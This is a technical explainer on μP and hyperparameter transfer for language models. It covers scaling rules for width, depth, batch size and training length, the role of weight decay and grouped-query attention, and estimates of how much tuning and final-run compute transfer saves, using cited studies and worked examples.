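The argument also applies to deeper networks. A layer multiplies its n inputs by weights and adds up the products. With random initial weights, the products have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n. Gradient descent computes the changes to the weights from the layer's own inputs, so the changes line up with those inputs and their products add up to a sum that grows as n. To keep the total steady as n grows, a hidden layer needs initial weights of size 1/√n and changes of size 1/n. SP scales the initial weights correctly but not the changes.

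Yang and colleagues derive the full rules from three requirements. The values inside the network must keep the same typical size at every width, and the output must not grow without bound as width increases. Every weight must also change as much as it can without causing divergence, which is why the method is called maximal update parametrization (μP).

The right learning rate also depends on the optimizer. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each gradient by its own recent size, so the learning rate sets the size of the change. Changes to hidden and output weights should scale as 1/n, so their Adam learning rates should too. Input weights act on a vocabulary whose size doesn't depend on width, so their changes should stay constant. SGD uses the raw gradients, which already shrink as 1/n for hidden and input weights. The hidden learning rate can therefore stay constant, but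 the input rate has to grow with n to offset the shrinking gradients.

| Setting | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | constant | 1/n | 1/n² (SP: 1/n) |
| SGD learning rate | n (SP: constant) | constant | 1/n (SP: constant) |
| Adam learning rate | constant | 1/n (SP: constant) | 1/n (SP: constant) |

The entries show only how each setting scales with width, n. For hidden and output weights, n is the number of inputs, and for input weights it is the number of outputs. SP differs from μP only where the table gives a second value.

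μP also requires transformers to divide attention scores by d instead of the usual √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. Dividing by √d suits unrelated random vectors, but training makes queries and keys correlated, so their dot product grows in proportion to d.

Published versions of these rules can look different but describe the same network. Suppose the network multiplies a weight by a fixed factor A before using it, and the weight has initial standard deviation B and Adam learning rate C. Multiplying A by any number and dividing B and C by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged throughout training. A developer can therefore keep the variance and learning rate of the output weights constant and multiply the output by 1/n instead. This form also lets the input and output layers share one embedding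 table, as they do in many transformers.

### An example: from width 256 to width 4,096

Suppose a search with Adam at width 256 finds a best learning rate of 0.002, and the developer wants to train a model 16 times as wide, at width 4,096. The learning rate and embedding scale in this example are invented, but the widths come from the largest test in *Tensor Programs V*, which transferred hyperparameters from a model with about 40 million parameters to one with 6.7 billion. The developer makes μP and SP identical at width 256 and keeps the number of attention heads fixed, so the length of each query vector grows from 32 to 512.

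| Setting | Width 256 | Width 4,096 under μP | Width 4,096 under SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, initial standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Embeddings, learning rate | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Square hidden matrices, initial standard deviation | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Square hidden matrices, learning rate | 0.002 | 0.000125 | 0.002 |
| Output weights, initial standard deviation | 0.0625 | 0.0039 | 0.0156 |
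| Output weights, learning rate | 0.002 | 0.000125 | 0.002 |
| Attention scale | 0.177 | 0.011 | 0.044 |

The developer copies only the master learning rate, 0.002, and the rules set each layer's rate from it. Lowering the SP learning rate to 0.000125 would fix the hidden and output layers but make the embeddings learn 16 times more slowly. If the larger model had more attention heads of the same length instead of longer ones, as in the GPT-3 family, the attention scale would stay at 0.177.

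### The procedure and its limits

The transfer itself takes three steps:

1. Write the target model in μP.
2. Tune a smaller version of it, the proxy model.
3. Copy the tuned hyperparameters to the target model without tuning it further.

The first step is easy to get wrong, so Yang and colleagues recommend training networks of several widths for a few steps and measuring the typical size of the values in every layer. If the sizes grow or shrink steadily with width, the code contains an error. They also advise starting the output and query weights at zero. Random starting values there noticeably affect a narrow proxy but barely affect a wide target, and this difference can shift the best settings.

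The proxy can't be arbitrarily small. In the language-model experiments in "Tensor Programs V", transfer generally worked when the proxy had at least a width of about 256, a depth of 4, a batch of 32 sequences, a sequence length of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. Queries and keys with very few dimensions made the search results noisy, so the paper suggests keeping them at about 32 dimensions even when the rest of the proxy is narrower.

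The hyperparameters that transfer are the learning rate and its schedule, Adam's averaging constants, the initial scale of each layer, and fixed multipliers such as the one on the attention scores. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, did not transfer well. Both mainly prevent a model from memorizing its training data, so the right amount of each depends on how much data there is, while μP's rules adjust only for the model's width.

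The theory covers transfer across width. *Tensor Programs V* also reports transfer across depth, batch size, sequence length and training length, but only as an experimental finding. Transfer across depth was the least reliable. The best initial scale differed between shallow and deep models, and transfer failed altogether in transformers that normalize their values after each block instead of before it.

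### What mathematicians have proved

*Tensor Programs V* explains the idea with an analogy. Suppose a result depends on c times the sum of n random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum grows as √n, so the best c shrinks as n grows. If we write c as α/√n, the problem approaches a fixed form as n grows, so the best α for a large n is also nearly the best for an even larger one. μP rescales a network's hyperparameters in a similar way. It has to rescale all of them together, because if one is scaled wrongly, the best values of the others change to compensate.

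Greg Yang and Edward Hu had proved in earlier work that μP is the only scheme of its kind under which every layer learns useful internal features as width goes to infinity. Yang and Etai Littwin extended the theory to Adam and similar optimizers in 2023, as *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) recounts. These theorems describe what an infinitely wide network can learn. They don't prove that the best learning rate also converges, and *Tensor Programs V* gives mainly an intuitive argument for that claim.

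*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) presents what it calls the first proof of that claim. As width grows, the best learning rate at any training step approaches a nonzero constant under μP but shifts toward zero under SP. The proof applies to multilayer networks without nonlinear functions, so it doesn't cover transformers.

The theory also assumes that a model's width is much larger than its number of training steps, which isn't true in real training. One of Yang and colleagues' proxy models had a width of 256 and trained for 100,000 steps. The theory doesn't explain why transfer is useful, either. The proxy must be wide enough that more width would barely change its best settings, yet narrow enough that a larger model is still clearly better. Yang and colleagues found that such widths exist, but left the reason as an open question. For language models of practical size,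 hyperparameter transfer is therefore an observed pattern that the theory motivates well but does not guarantee.

### Weight decay and modern training

Blake, Eichenberg and colleagues (2024) found in *u-μP* that transfer depended on details of the original experiments. They reproduced the transfer with the original setup, which used a constant learning rate and many passes over a small dataset. When they switched to a standard setup modelled on Meta's Llama, the best learning rate changed with width even under μP. They restored the transfer by removing the trainable parameters from the normalization layers and making weight decay independent of the learning rate.

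The second change matters because the common version of the AdamW optimizer multiplies weight decay by the learning rate. With a decay setting of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.002, each weight shrinks by 0.02% per step. In the example above, μP lowers the hidden layers' learning rate 16-fold at width 4,096, which reduces the shrinkage to 0.00125%. Independent weight decay keeps it at 0.02%, as does raising the decay setting to 1.6 for those layers.

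In *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that the assumptions behind μP's learning rates held only briefly at the start of training in their experiments. After that, weight decay kept the relative changes in the network similar across widths. They conclude that μP mostly acts like a learning-rate warmup, and that a modified warmup can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites several studies with similar findings. A developer who combines μP with independent weight decay still gets transfer, so these findings undermine the standard explanation more than the method. But some of the benefit usually credited to μP may come from weight decay.

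*GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same correction for weight decay and tests it on models of three sizes, with 26 to 177 million parameters outside the embeddings. The variance of the best learning rate across sizes was 1.34 under SP, 0.048 under ordinary μP and 0.006 with the corrected weight decay. The variance of the best weight decay was 0.75 with the correction, lower than the 1.38 under ordinary μP but higher than the 0.38 under SP. The evidence that the learning rate transfers with the correction is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the weight decay does.

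Blake and colleagues' method, u-μP, combines μP with unit scaling, which starts all weights, activations and gradients at a typical size of 1. Numbers of that size fit well in the 8-bit formats that run faster on recent hardware. For hidden weights, u-μP is equivalent to μP. It sets the initial standard deviation to 1, multiplies the weights by 1/√n when they are used and makes the learning rate proportional to 1/√n. Fixing the initial scale simplifies tuning, because the learning rate matters relative to that scale and the two would otherwise have to be tuned together.

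u-μP departs from the theory by lowering the embedding learning rate as 1/√n, where n is the width, instead of keeping it constant as μP does. Blake and colleagues made this change because it gave better results. From width 256 to 4,096, the embedding learning rate would fall fourfold. The theory describes behaviour at infinite width, so it may not be the best guide at the widths developers use.

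### Depth

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of values, so a deeper model accumulates more additions. Depth rules therefore multiply each layer's output by m^(−α) and the hidden learning rate by m^(α−1), where m is the depth of the target divided by the depth of the proxy. If the target is 16 times as deep, α = 1 divides each layer's output by 16 and leaves the learning rate unchanged, while α = 1/2 divides both by 4. With either value, a training step changes each layer's contribution one-sixteenth as much, which offsets having 16 times as many layers.

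*Don't be lazy* (2025) introduced CompleteP, which uses α = 1. In its experiments, the best learning rate and initial scale shifted with depth under SP, μP and α = 1/2. The title refers to "lazy" layers, which change so little during training that they respond almost linearly to their own weights and don't use their full capacity. This happens with α = 1/2 because each layer's weights change less as the network gets deeper. Chickering and colleagues reach α = 1 by a different argument. If the outputs of L layers can all point in the same direction, their sum grows as L, so each must shrink as 1/L.

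*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) found good transfer with both values of α, and a slightly lower loss with α = 1/2 in its largest model. It also points out that the public code for CompleteP sets Adam's constant ε in a way that contradicts CompleteP's own rules. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size plus ε. Because gradients shrink as networks get wider, a fixed ε can eventually outweigh them and slow learning. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) favours α = 1 again. With the Scion optimizer, only that value made the loss fall consistently with depth, though the paper doesn't consider it necessary for transfer. The choice of α therefore seems to affect a deep model's performance more than whether its hyperparameters transfer.

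### Batch size and training length

Target models usually train on far more text than their proxies, and in larger batches. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate needs adjusting for each of these changes, although the small experiments in *Tensor Programs V* had suggested otherwise.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive their rule for batch size by treating training as a random walk with a drift. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the right direction, and a batch κ times larger has √κ times less noise. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which for small batches is mostly noise, so the larger batch increases the useful part of each step by a factor of √κ. Raising the learning rate by the same factor makes each step κ times more productive. The model takes κ times fewer steps over the same text, so its total progress and accumulated noise are unchanged.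 This argument is exact only in the limit of very small steps, and they expect it to fail for very large batches.

The rule for longer training is mainly empirical. With the batch size fixed, the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps. Together, the two rules multiply the learning rate by

√(m_B/m_D),

where m_B and m_D are the factors by which batch size and training tokens increase. If the target in the earlier example trained on 100 times as much text as its proxy, in batches 25 times as large, its hidden learning rate would halve again, to about 0.00006. The same factor applies to weight decay, on top of the adjustment for width. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested these rules on one dataset and one learning-rate schedule. Other researchers whom they cite found that the learning rate falls with training length by a power between 0.3 and 0.7, depending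 on model size, which is compatible with a square root but doesn't establish it.

They also extended transfer to separate settings for each type of component, such as attention weights and normalization layers. Tuning every component at every depth separately would take too many trials, so they gave each type one factor and each depth another, and multiplied the two. With 13 types and 10 layers, for example, a developer would search for 23 factors per hyperparameter instead of 130. Continuing the search without this restriction, with a separate learning rate for each type at each depth, brought almost no further improvement.

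### Shared attention heads

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. The key and value matrices have n inputs but only n/r outputs, where r is the number of query heads in each group. Ordinary μP treats them like any other hidden matrix. Chickering and colleagues found that the best learning rate then changes with r.

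Their correction uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They require each update to have a norm of the same order as the initial matrix. The initial norm is proportional to 1 + 1/√r, and an Adam update with learning rate η has a norm proportional to ηn/√r. Setting the two equal, and scaling the result so that r = 1 gives the ordinary rule, multiplies the learning rate of the key and value matrices by

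(1 + √r)/2.

The factor is 1.5 for r = 4, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and 1.9 for r = 8, as in the 70-billion-parameter version. The theory describes what happens as r becomes very large, but r rarely exceeds 16 in practice, so whether the correction helps must be tested experimentally.

The experiments support it only partly. Chickering and colleagues compared proxies of 136 million parameters with a target of 1.2 billion, at 20 tokens per parameter. The best learning rate matched the target's for one of four proxies under ordinary μP and for two of four with the correction. In the other cases, the proxy's best rate was about 1.4 times the target's, which is the spacing between the rates tested on the proxies. Transfer also became noisier as more query heads shared each key, and Chickering and colleagues suggest that developers who depend on transfer may do better to avoid grouped-query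 attention.

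## How much of the cost of tuning does the transfer remove?

Hyperparameter transfer greatly reduces the compute each trial needs. In the largest experiment in *Tensor Programs V*, a trial on the proxy model took about 1/170 of the compute of the same trial on the target model. But without transfer, no developer would have run hundreds of trials on the target, so the actual saving is much smaller than that ratio implies. Compared with what developers would have done instead, transfer probably saves a few percent of their research compute, and may save nothing.

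### The searches for BERT-large and GPT-3

Yang and colleagues tuned BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter model that learns to fill in missing words, using a proxy with 13 million parameters. The proxy was narrower and shallower than BERT-large, with 10 layers of width 256. They searched over six settings: two learning rates, and multipliers for the output, the attention scores, the normalization layers and the biases. They drew 256 of the 16,875 possible combinations at random and trained the proxy with each for 100,000 steps, a tenth of BERT-large's full run.

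A step of the proxy took 1/22 as much compute as a step of BERT-large, and a trial took 1/220 as much as a full BERT-large pretraining. All 256 trials therefore took about as much compute as 1.2 pretrainings, which Yang and colleagues describe as roughly one. They also used the settings for the smaller BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. The search would have been a poor use of compute for BERT-base alone, since it took as much as six BERT-base pretrainings.

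The search for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 was much cheaper relative to its target. The team kept the model's 32 layers but cut its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters. It then drew random values for the learning rate, the initial scale and four multipliers, and trained 350 proxies on 4 billion tokens each and 117 on 16 billion. The target trained on 300 billion. By the 6ND shortcut, the cost of the search as a fraction of pretraining is

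(4 × 10^7) × (350 × 4 × 10^9 + 117 × 16 × 10^9) / ((6.7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11)) = 0.065,

which Yang and colleagues round to 7%. In absolute terms, the search took 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP and the pretraining 1.2 × 10^22.

The 6.5% is approximate. Of the 467 trials, 101 diverged, and if the team stopped those early, the true figure could be as low as 4.8%. It could also be higher, because the formula leaves out part of the arithmetic of attention, which shrinks more slowly than the parameter count as a model gets narrower. Small models also use GPUs inefficiently, as the team found in its translation experiments, so the search may have taken a larger share of machine time than of FLOP. But small trials fit on single GPUs, so a developer can run many at once without tying up a cluster.

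More than half of the tuning compute went into the 16-billion-token trials, which the team ran to check that trial length didn't change the best settings. The results agreed well with those of the 4-billion-token trials. The shorter trials alone would have used 2.8% as much compute as pretraining, though a developer today would correct the learning rate for their length.

### A search that nobody would have run

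Running the same trials on the 6.7-billion-parameter model would have cost

(350 × 4 × 10^9 + 117 × 16 × 10^9) / (3 × 10^11) = 10.9

times as much as pretraining it. If every trial had also run for the full 300 billion tokens, the search would have cost 467 pretrainings. Transfer would then seem to have cut the cost of tuning by a factor of 168 or about 7,200. Counting the final run as well, a developer would have needed 11.9 pretrainings' worth of compute without transfer and 1.07 with it, an apparent gain of 11.

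A saving is the difference between what a developer spends and what it would otherwise have spent, so none of these factors is a saving. The 10.9 pretrainings come to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about two fifths of the compute OpenAI used for the full GPT-3, a model 26 times larger than the one being tuned. A developer with that much compute would have trained a bigger model instead of perfecting the settings of a small one. Yang and colleagues write that practitioners have always guessed the settings of large models from those of small ones.

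For smaller models, the team did compare transfer with tuning the target model directly. On a translation model with 40 million parameters, it gave both methods the same amount of compute, which allowed 5 trials on the model itself or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. The team repeated each search 25 times and scored the results in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The median score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer. Direct tuning was also much less reliable, with a 25th percentile of 33.62, compared with 35.27 for transfer. On a larger translation model, with 211 million parameters, two of three direct searches ended with training diverging, while all three searches with transfer succeeded.

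These results are good evidence that proxy trials are a better use of tuning compute than trials on the target. When the team gave both methods the same number of trials instead of the same compute, direct tuning did slightly better with few trials, but the gap vanished as the number grew. However, the default settings in the public translation software scored 35.40 on the smaller model and 26.40 on the larger one, slightly above the median transfer search's 35.33 and 26.34. Someone presumably spent a lot on tuning those defaults, but a developer who could copy them didn't need to tune at all, so transfer had no tuning compute to save.

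### What would developers have done instead?

The cheapest alternative is a rule of thumb. Kaplan and colleagues published one for the learning rate in 2020:

η = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × ln N.

The learning-rate formula in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" needs no tuning runs, but it is unreliable for large models. It gives a learning rate of about 0.00008 for a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and zero at 12 billion.

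Developers have since fitted power laws to systematic sweeps. DeepSeek's version, as *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) reports it, depends only on compute:

η = 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250)

batch size = 0.2920 × C^0.3271 tokens.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, fitted what they call the Step Law, which uses model size and data separately:

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

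batch size = 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens.

For a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, DeepSeek's law gives a learning rate of 0.00054 and the Step Law gives 0.00059, both about seven times Kaplan and colleagues' value. Their batch sizes differ more, at 4.9 million tokens for DeepSeek's law and 2.1 million for the Step Law.

Anyone can use these laws once they are published, but establishing them takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs. If the average model had half a billion parameters, that is 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as the full GPT-3. They trained 120 models with a billion parameters each just to test the law's prediction at one point, and those runs alone took six times the compute of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3. But a developer needs to run such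 a sweep only once and can use the law for many models. The whole sweep would have taken less than 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used for Llama 3 405B.

In that test, the Step Law's settings gave a loss 0.09% above the best that Li and colleagues found, while Kaplan's and DeepSeek's rules both gave losses more than 0.9% above it. The comparison favours the Step Law because Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a small fixed value at the end of each run. Their experiments show that the best learning rate is lower under the more common schedule, which ends at a tenth of the peak. Still, a published rule that doesn't suit the developer's setup can save compute on tuning but waste it in the final run.

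The laws also differ on how the best learning rate changes with the number of training tokens. It rises in the Step Law, but it falls in the law that *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* fits and in a Microsoft law that Li and colleagues cite. The Step Law raises the batch size along with the data, which accounts for some of the difference, but a developer can't safely assume that someone else's law will fit a new setup.

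A more cautious developer would run a small sweep and extrapolate. Suppose it trains models of 100 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with five learning rates for each size. These 15 runs take

5 × 120 × ((10^8)² + (3 × 10^8)² + (10^9)²) = 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

The table compares this with the other options for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3.

| Way of choosing the settings | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to pretraining |
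|---|---|---|
| Published rule or law | none | 0 |
| Small sweep at three sizes (invented) | 6.6 × 10^20 | 5.5% |
| Transfer from a 40-million-parameter proxy | 7.9 × 10^20 | 6.5% |
| The same trials on the target | 1.3 × 10^23 | 10.9 times |
| A new sweep like Li and colleagues' | about 3 × 10^23 | about 25 times |

The small sweep uses slightly less compute than the search with transfer. It covers only the learning rate, whereas Yang and colleagues searched six settings at once. In their search, however, the learning rate and the initial scale had the largest effects, and they left three of the other four settings at their default values. Transfer therefore saves little or no tuning compute for a developer who would otherwise have extrapolated from a small sweep, but it is a more reliable way to get from the small models to the large one.

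Transfer can also take a lot of compute. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* compares it with a fitted law for a mixture-of-experts model that uses 1.3 billion of its 12 billion parameters for each token and trains on 500 billion tokens. To fit the law, the team trained 26 small models on about 120 billion tokens each. Counting only the parameters in use, this took 1.1 times as much compute as the target run. The proxy for transfer used 290 million parameters per token and trained on about 200 billion tokens, so each trial took 9% of the target run's compute. Searching five learning rates and six initial scales in two successive sweeps would take ten trials, or 0.9 target runs, and training all 30 combinations would take 2.7. The fitted law gave the better model. Tuning took little compute in the GPT-3 experiment because the proxy was tiny and the trials were very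 short, which μP permits but doesn't guarantee will work.

### From the tuning bill to the whole budget

A developer's compute also pays for experiments with data and network design, for failed runs and for the final run. Let s be the share of the whole budget that goes to tuning, and r the fraction of tuning compute that transfer removes. The developer can then do the same work with 1 − sr of its old budget, so the old budget stretches by a factor of

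1/(1 − sr).

| Share spent on tuning, s | Transfer removes half | Transfer removes 90% | Transfer removes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |

When s is small, it matters much more than r. The formula assumes that the developer expands all its activities in proportion. If the developer instead put all the spare compute into the final run, that run could grow by more. For example, if final runs use 10% of the budget and tuning uses 5%, cutting tuning by 90% would free enough compute to make the final run 45% larger. But the developer would have to hold its other research constant while training a much larger model.

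### How much compute goes to tuning?

No frontier developer has published its value of s. The available estimates give only an upper limit, because they separate final training runs from all other spending but don't break that other spending down. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, which are smaller Chinese developers. The remaining 77 to 90% includes tuning as well as synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

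The estimate for OpenAI is rough. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, which put 2024 spending at 3 billion dollars for training compute and 1 billion for research compute. The research figure was spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it to 2 billion, for a total of 5 billion. The cost of the final runs is even less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, running for 90 to 165 days at 1.50 to 3 dollars per GPU-hour, which gives a range of 130 million to 1.2 billion dollars. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

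More open projects show a similar pattern. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that development took 82% of the GPU hours for a family of language models, or 6.85 million of 8.34 million. For pretraining alone, the share was 68.5%. Development includes hyperparameter searches, but the study doesn't separate them from failed runs, tests of data mixtures and ablations (experiments that remove or change one component at a time). For Moshi, a speech model, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) finds that final runs took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and the training stage. Failed runs and ablations each took about a tenth of development compute. Only 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, so a method that mainly reduces the compute needed for small trials would have saved little.

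If tuning took a tenth of OpenAI's spending outside final runs, much as ablations did for Moshi, s would be 9%. Removing 90% of the tuning cost would then stretch the budget by a factor of 1.09. That is a guess, and 90% is probably too generous, because developers without μP also did most of their tuning on small models. A factor of 1.00 to 1.05 seems more likely. To reach 1.25, a developer would have to save a fifth of its entire budget, so tuning would have to take at least that much.

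The search should also use less compute relative to training as models grow, if the proxy can stay the same size. The search for the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 0.25% as much compute as training the full GPT-3. Yang and colleagues expect one search to serve a whole family of models, although they did not test the resulting settings on the largest model.

### Costs that transfer adds

The 6.5% omits some of the compute and risk that transfer involves. Yang and colleagues' check for mistakes in the code takes almost no compute, but an error a developer misses could spoil the final run.

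When the team first trained GPT-3 with the transferred settings, training diverged repeatedly. The team traced the problem to underflow, in which some values in the backward pass became too small for the 16-bit format and turned into zeros. It then trained the model successfully in 32-bit precision. Yang and colleagues suspect that the transferred settings were more aggressive than the original ones, with a higher learning rate for some of the weights. The 6.5% doesn't include the failed attempts or the slower arithmetic. If the change of format made the final run just 7% slower, it added more machine time than the search would have taken at the same efficiency.

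Some tuning also remains. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for adapting BERT to particular tasks by hand, after training the full-size model, because settings that prevent memorization don't transfer well. They also warn that the results of a search may not carry over to different data or tasks, so a developer that changes its data or network design may have to repeat the search. Each search takes 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Ten repetitions would use 65% as much compute as pretraining the 6.7-billion-parameter model, but only 2.5% as much as pretraining the full GPT-3.

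## Does hyperparameter transfer also lower the cost of the final training run?

Transferred settings can reduce the compute needed for the final run, by an amount that depends mostly on the settings they replace. When Yang and colleagues compared μP with OpenAI's 2020 settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, the drop in loss was equivalent to using 1.6 to 2.6 times as much compute, though other changes contributed to it. In better controlled experiments on models with about a billion parameters, improved settings are usually equivalent to 1.1 to 1.3 times as much compute. A developer who already has a good fitted law for the learning rate may save no compute by using transferred settings.

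To measure the gain, one can train the same model with the same compute under both sets of settings, then convert the difference in loss into compute. Few studies make that conversion, so several of the factors below were calculated using the methods from earlier sections.

### The GPT-3 comparison

In its largest test, *Tensor Programs V* compared the μP model's results with those from a new run of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 using OpenAI's original settings, and with the results OpenAI had published for that model and for the 13-billion-parameter version. Lower is better for loss and perplexity, and higher is better for the other tests.

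| Test | μP, 6.7 billion | Re-run, 6.7 billion | Published, 6.7 billion | Published, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | | |
| Perplexity on WikiText-103 | 8.56 | 9.13 | | |
| Perplexity on Penn Treebank | 11.4 | 13.0 | | |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
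| HellaSwag, several examples | 72.4% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 71.3% |

In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The μP model beat the re-run on every listed result except LAMBADA with several examples, where it did worse than both older models of its size. Yang and colleagues judge it comparable to the 13-billion-parameter model across their full set of tests. The larger model took about 1.9 times as much compute, which gives a rough measure of the gain.

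The validation losses give a similar range. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the Epoch refit predicts a reducible loss of 0.316. Cutting it by 0.05, the gap between the two runs, is equivalent to a compute factor of

(0.316/0.266)^5.61 ≈ 2.6.

The unrounded original Chinchilla constants give a factor of 2.3. A third conversion uses the paired losses and savings in *Don't be lazy*, which imply that total loss falls roughly as C^(−0.056). The gap then corresponds to a factor of only 1.6. None of these conversions was fitted to OpenAI's data. The losses also have only two decimals, and rounding alone could move the 2.6 to anything between 2.1 and 3.3.

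A gap of 0.05 is far too large to be chance, since identical runs differ by about 0.1% in loss, or 0.002. But the two runs differed in more than their hyperparameters. The μP model used relative attention, which uses the distances between tokens. The re-run used absolute positions, like OpenAI's original, by a mistake the team discovered only after finishing the experiments. The μP model also ran in 32-bit precision and the re-run in 16-bit. The team lacked the compute to repeat the baseline with either difference removed, so nobody knows how much of the 0.05 came from the hyperparameters.

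The change of precision also affects how useful the gain is. Yang and colleagues suggest that their search found good settings that researchers would normally miss because they tune for the numerical format. If those settings work only in 32-bit arithmetic, they save FLOP but not necessarily machine time. The team used Nvidia V100 GPUs, which are several times slower in 32-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, so training with half the FLOP could still have taken more GPU hours.

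Even a clean comparison would have measured μP against only one recipe, from 2020. OpenAI trained its 6.7-billion-parameter model with a peak learning rate of 0.00012. Later laws from DeepSeek and from Li and colleagues give a rate four to five times as high for the same model and data. If those laws are roughly right for this model, a developer could have improved on OpenAI's settings by raising the learning rate, without μP.

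The BERT experiments had a stronger baseline, the settings that Nvidia published for its own version of BERT. With the transferred settings, the test loss fell from 1.995 to 1.970 for BERT-base and from 1.731 to 1.683 for BERT-large. BERT fills in missing words, so the Chinchilla constants don't apply, but the two baseline models show how loss falls with compute. BERT-large takes 3.2 times as much compute as BERT-base judging by parameters, or 5.5 times judging by the speedups that *Tensor Programs V* reports for the proxy. Using that trend on a logarithmic scale gives a gain of 1.1 to 1.2 for BERT-base and 1.3 to 1.4 for BERT-large. On the smaller translation model, where the public defaults were probably heavily tuned, the gain was about zero.

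### How much compute can bad settings waste?

The useful baseline for measuring the gain from hyperparameter transfer in the final run is a run that finishes with settings someone considered reasonable. Compared with a run that never finishes, the gain has no upper limit. When Yang and colleagues copied a small model's settings to a larger one under SP, training diverged in both the translation and BERT experiments, but a developer would notice such a failure and lower the learning rate.

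Research on optimizers shows how poor such settings can be. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen and colleagues retuned ten optimizers, including AdamW, on models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW at the smallest size and only 1.1 times as fast at the largest, while researchers often claim that new optimizers are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Much of the claimed advantage had come from the AdamW baseline's settings. Wen and colleagues also found that changing only the learning rate in GPT-3's recipe for a model of about 100 million parameters could make training up to twice as fast. The baseline in the 6.7-billion-parameter comparison came from the same family of recipes, so ordinary tuning might account for most of the gain there.

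Published rules waste less compute. In the test by Li and colleagues, the rules from Kaplan and colleagues and from DeepSeek gave an excess loss of 0.9%, equivalent to a factor of about 1.2 in compute by either the refit or the exponent of 0.056. The Step Law's excess loss was equivalent to a factor of only about 1.02. The 1.2 may be too high because the test favoured the Step Law, but the experiment still gives a useful limit on what transfer could add. A developer already using within 2% of the least compute needed has almost nothing left to gain from a better learning rate and batch size, whether or not it finds them through transfer.

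### Does μP beat a well-tuned standard network?

Even the best single learning rate under SP is a compromise between layers, so μP might still have an advantage over a tuned SP model. μP had an advantage in Yang and colleagues' widest transformer, but they trained that model for only five passes over WikiText-2, a small dataset, and they normalized values after each block. They note that this design is much more sensitive to hyperparameters than the modern one, which normalizes before each block.

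Two larger studies followed in 2024. In *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, Lucas Lingle tested transfer in transformers with up to 10 billion parameters. The best learning rate carried over in most important cases, but not all. Trainable scale factors in the normalization layers were among the things that disrupted transfer. This supports using μP to predict a good learning rate, but it doesn't show that the μP model ends up better than a tuned SP model.

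Everett and colleagues made that comparison in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024). They trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters, using four parametrizations and three optimizers. Hyperparameters transferred under all four parametrizations when the learning rates scaled correctly. Standard parametrization (SP) with a separate learning-rate rule for each type of layer even did better than μP. This result removes the supposed advantage of μP's initial weights and multipliers, but the main part of μP is its use of a separate rule for each type of layer to scale the learning rate with width. The relevant comparison for compute is therefore between separate rates and one global rate.

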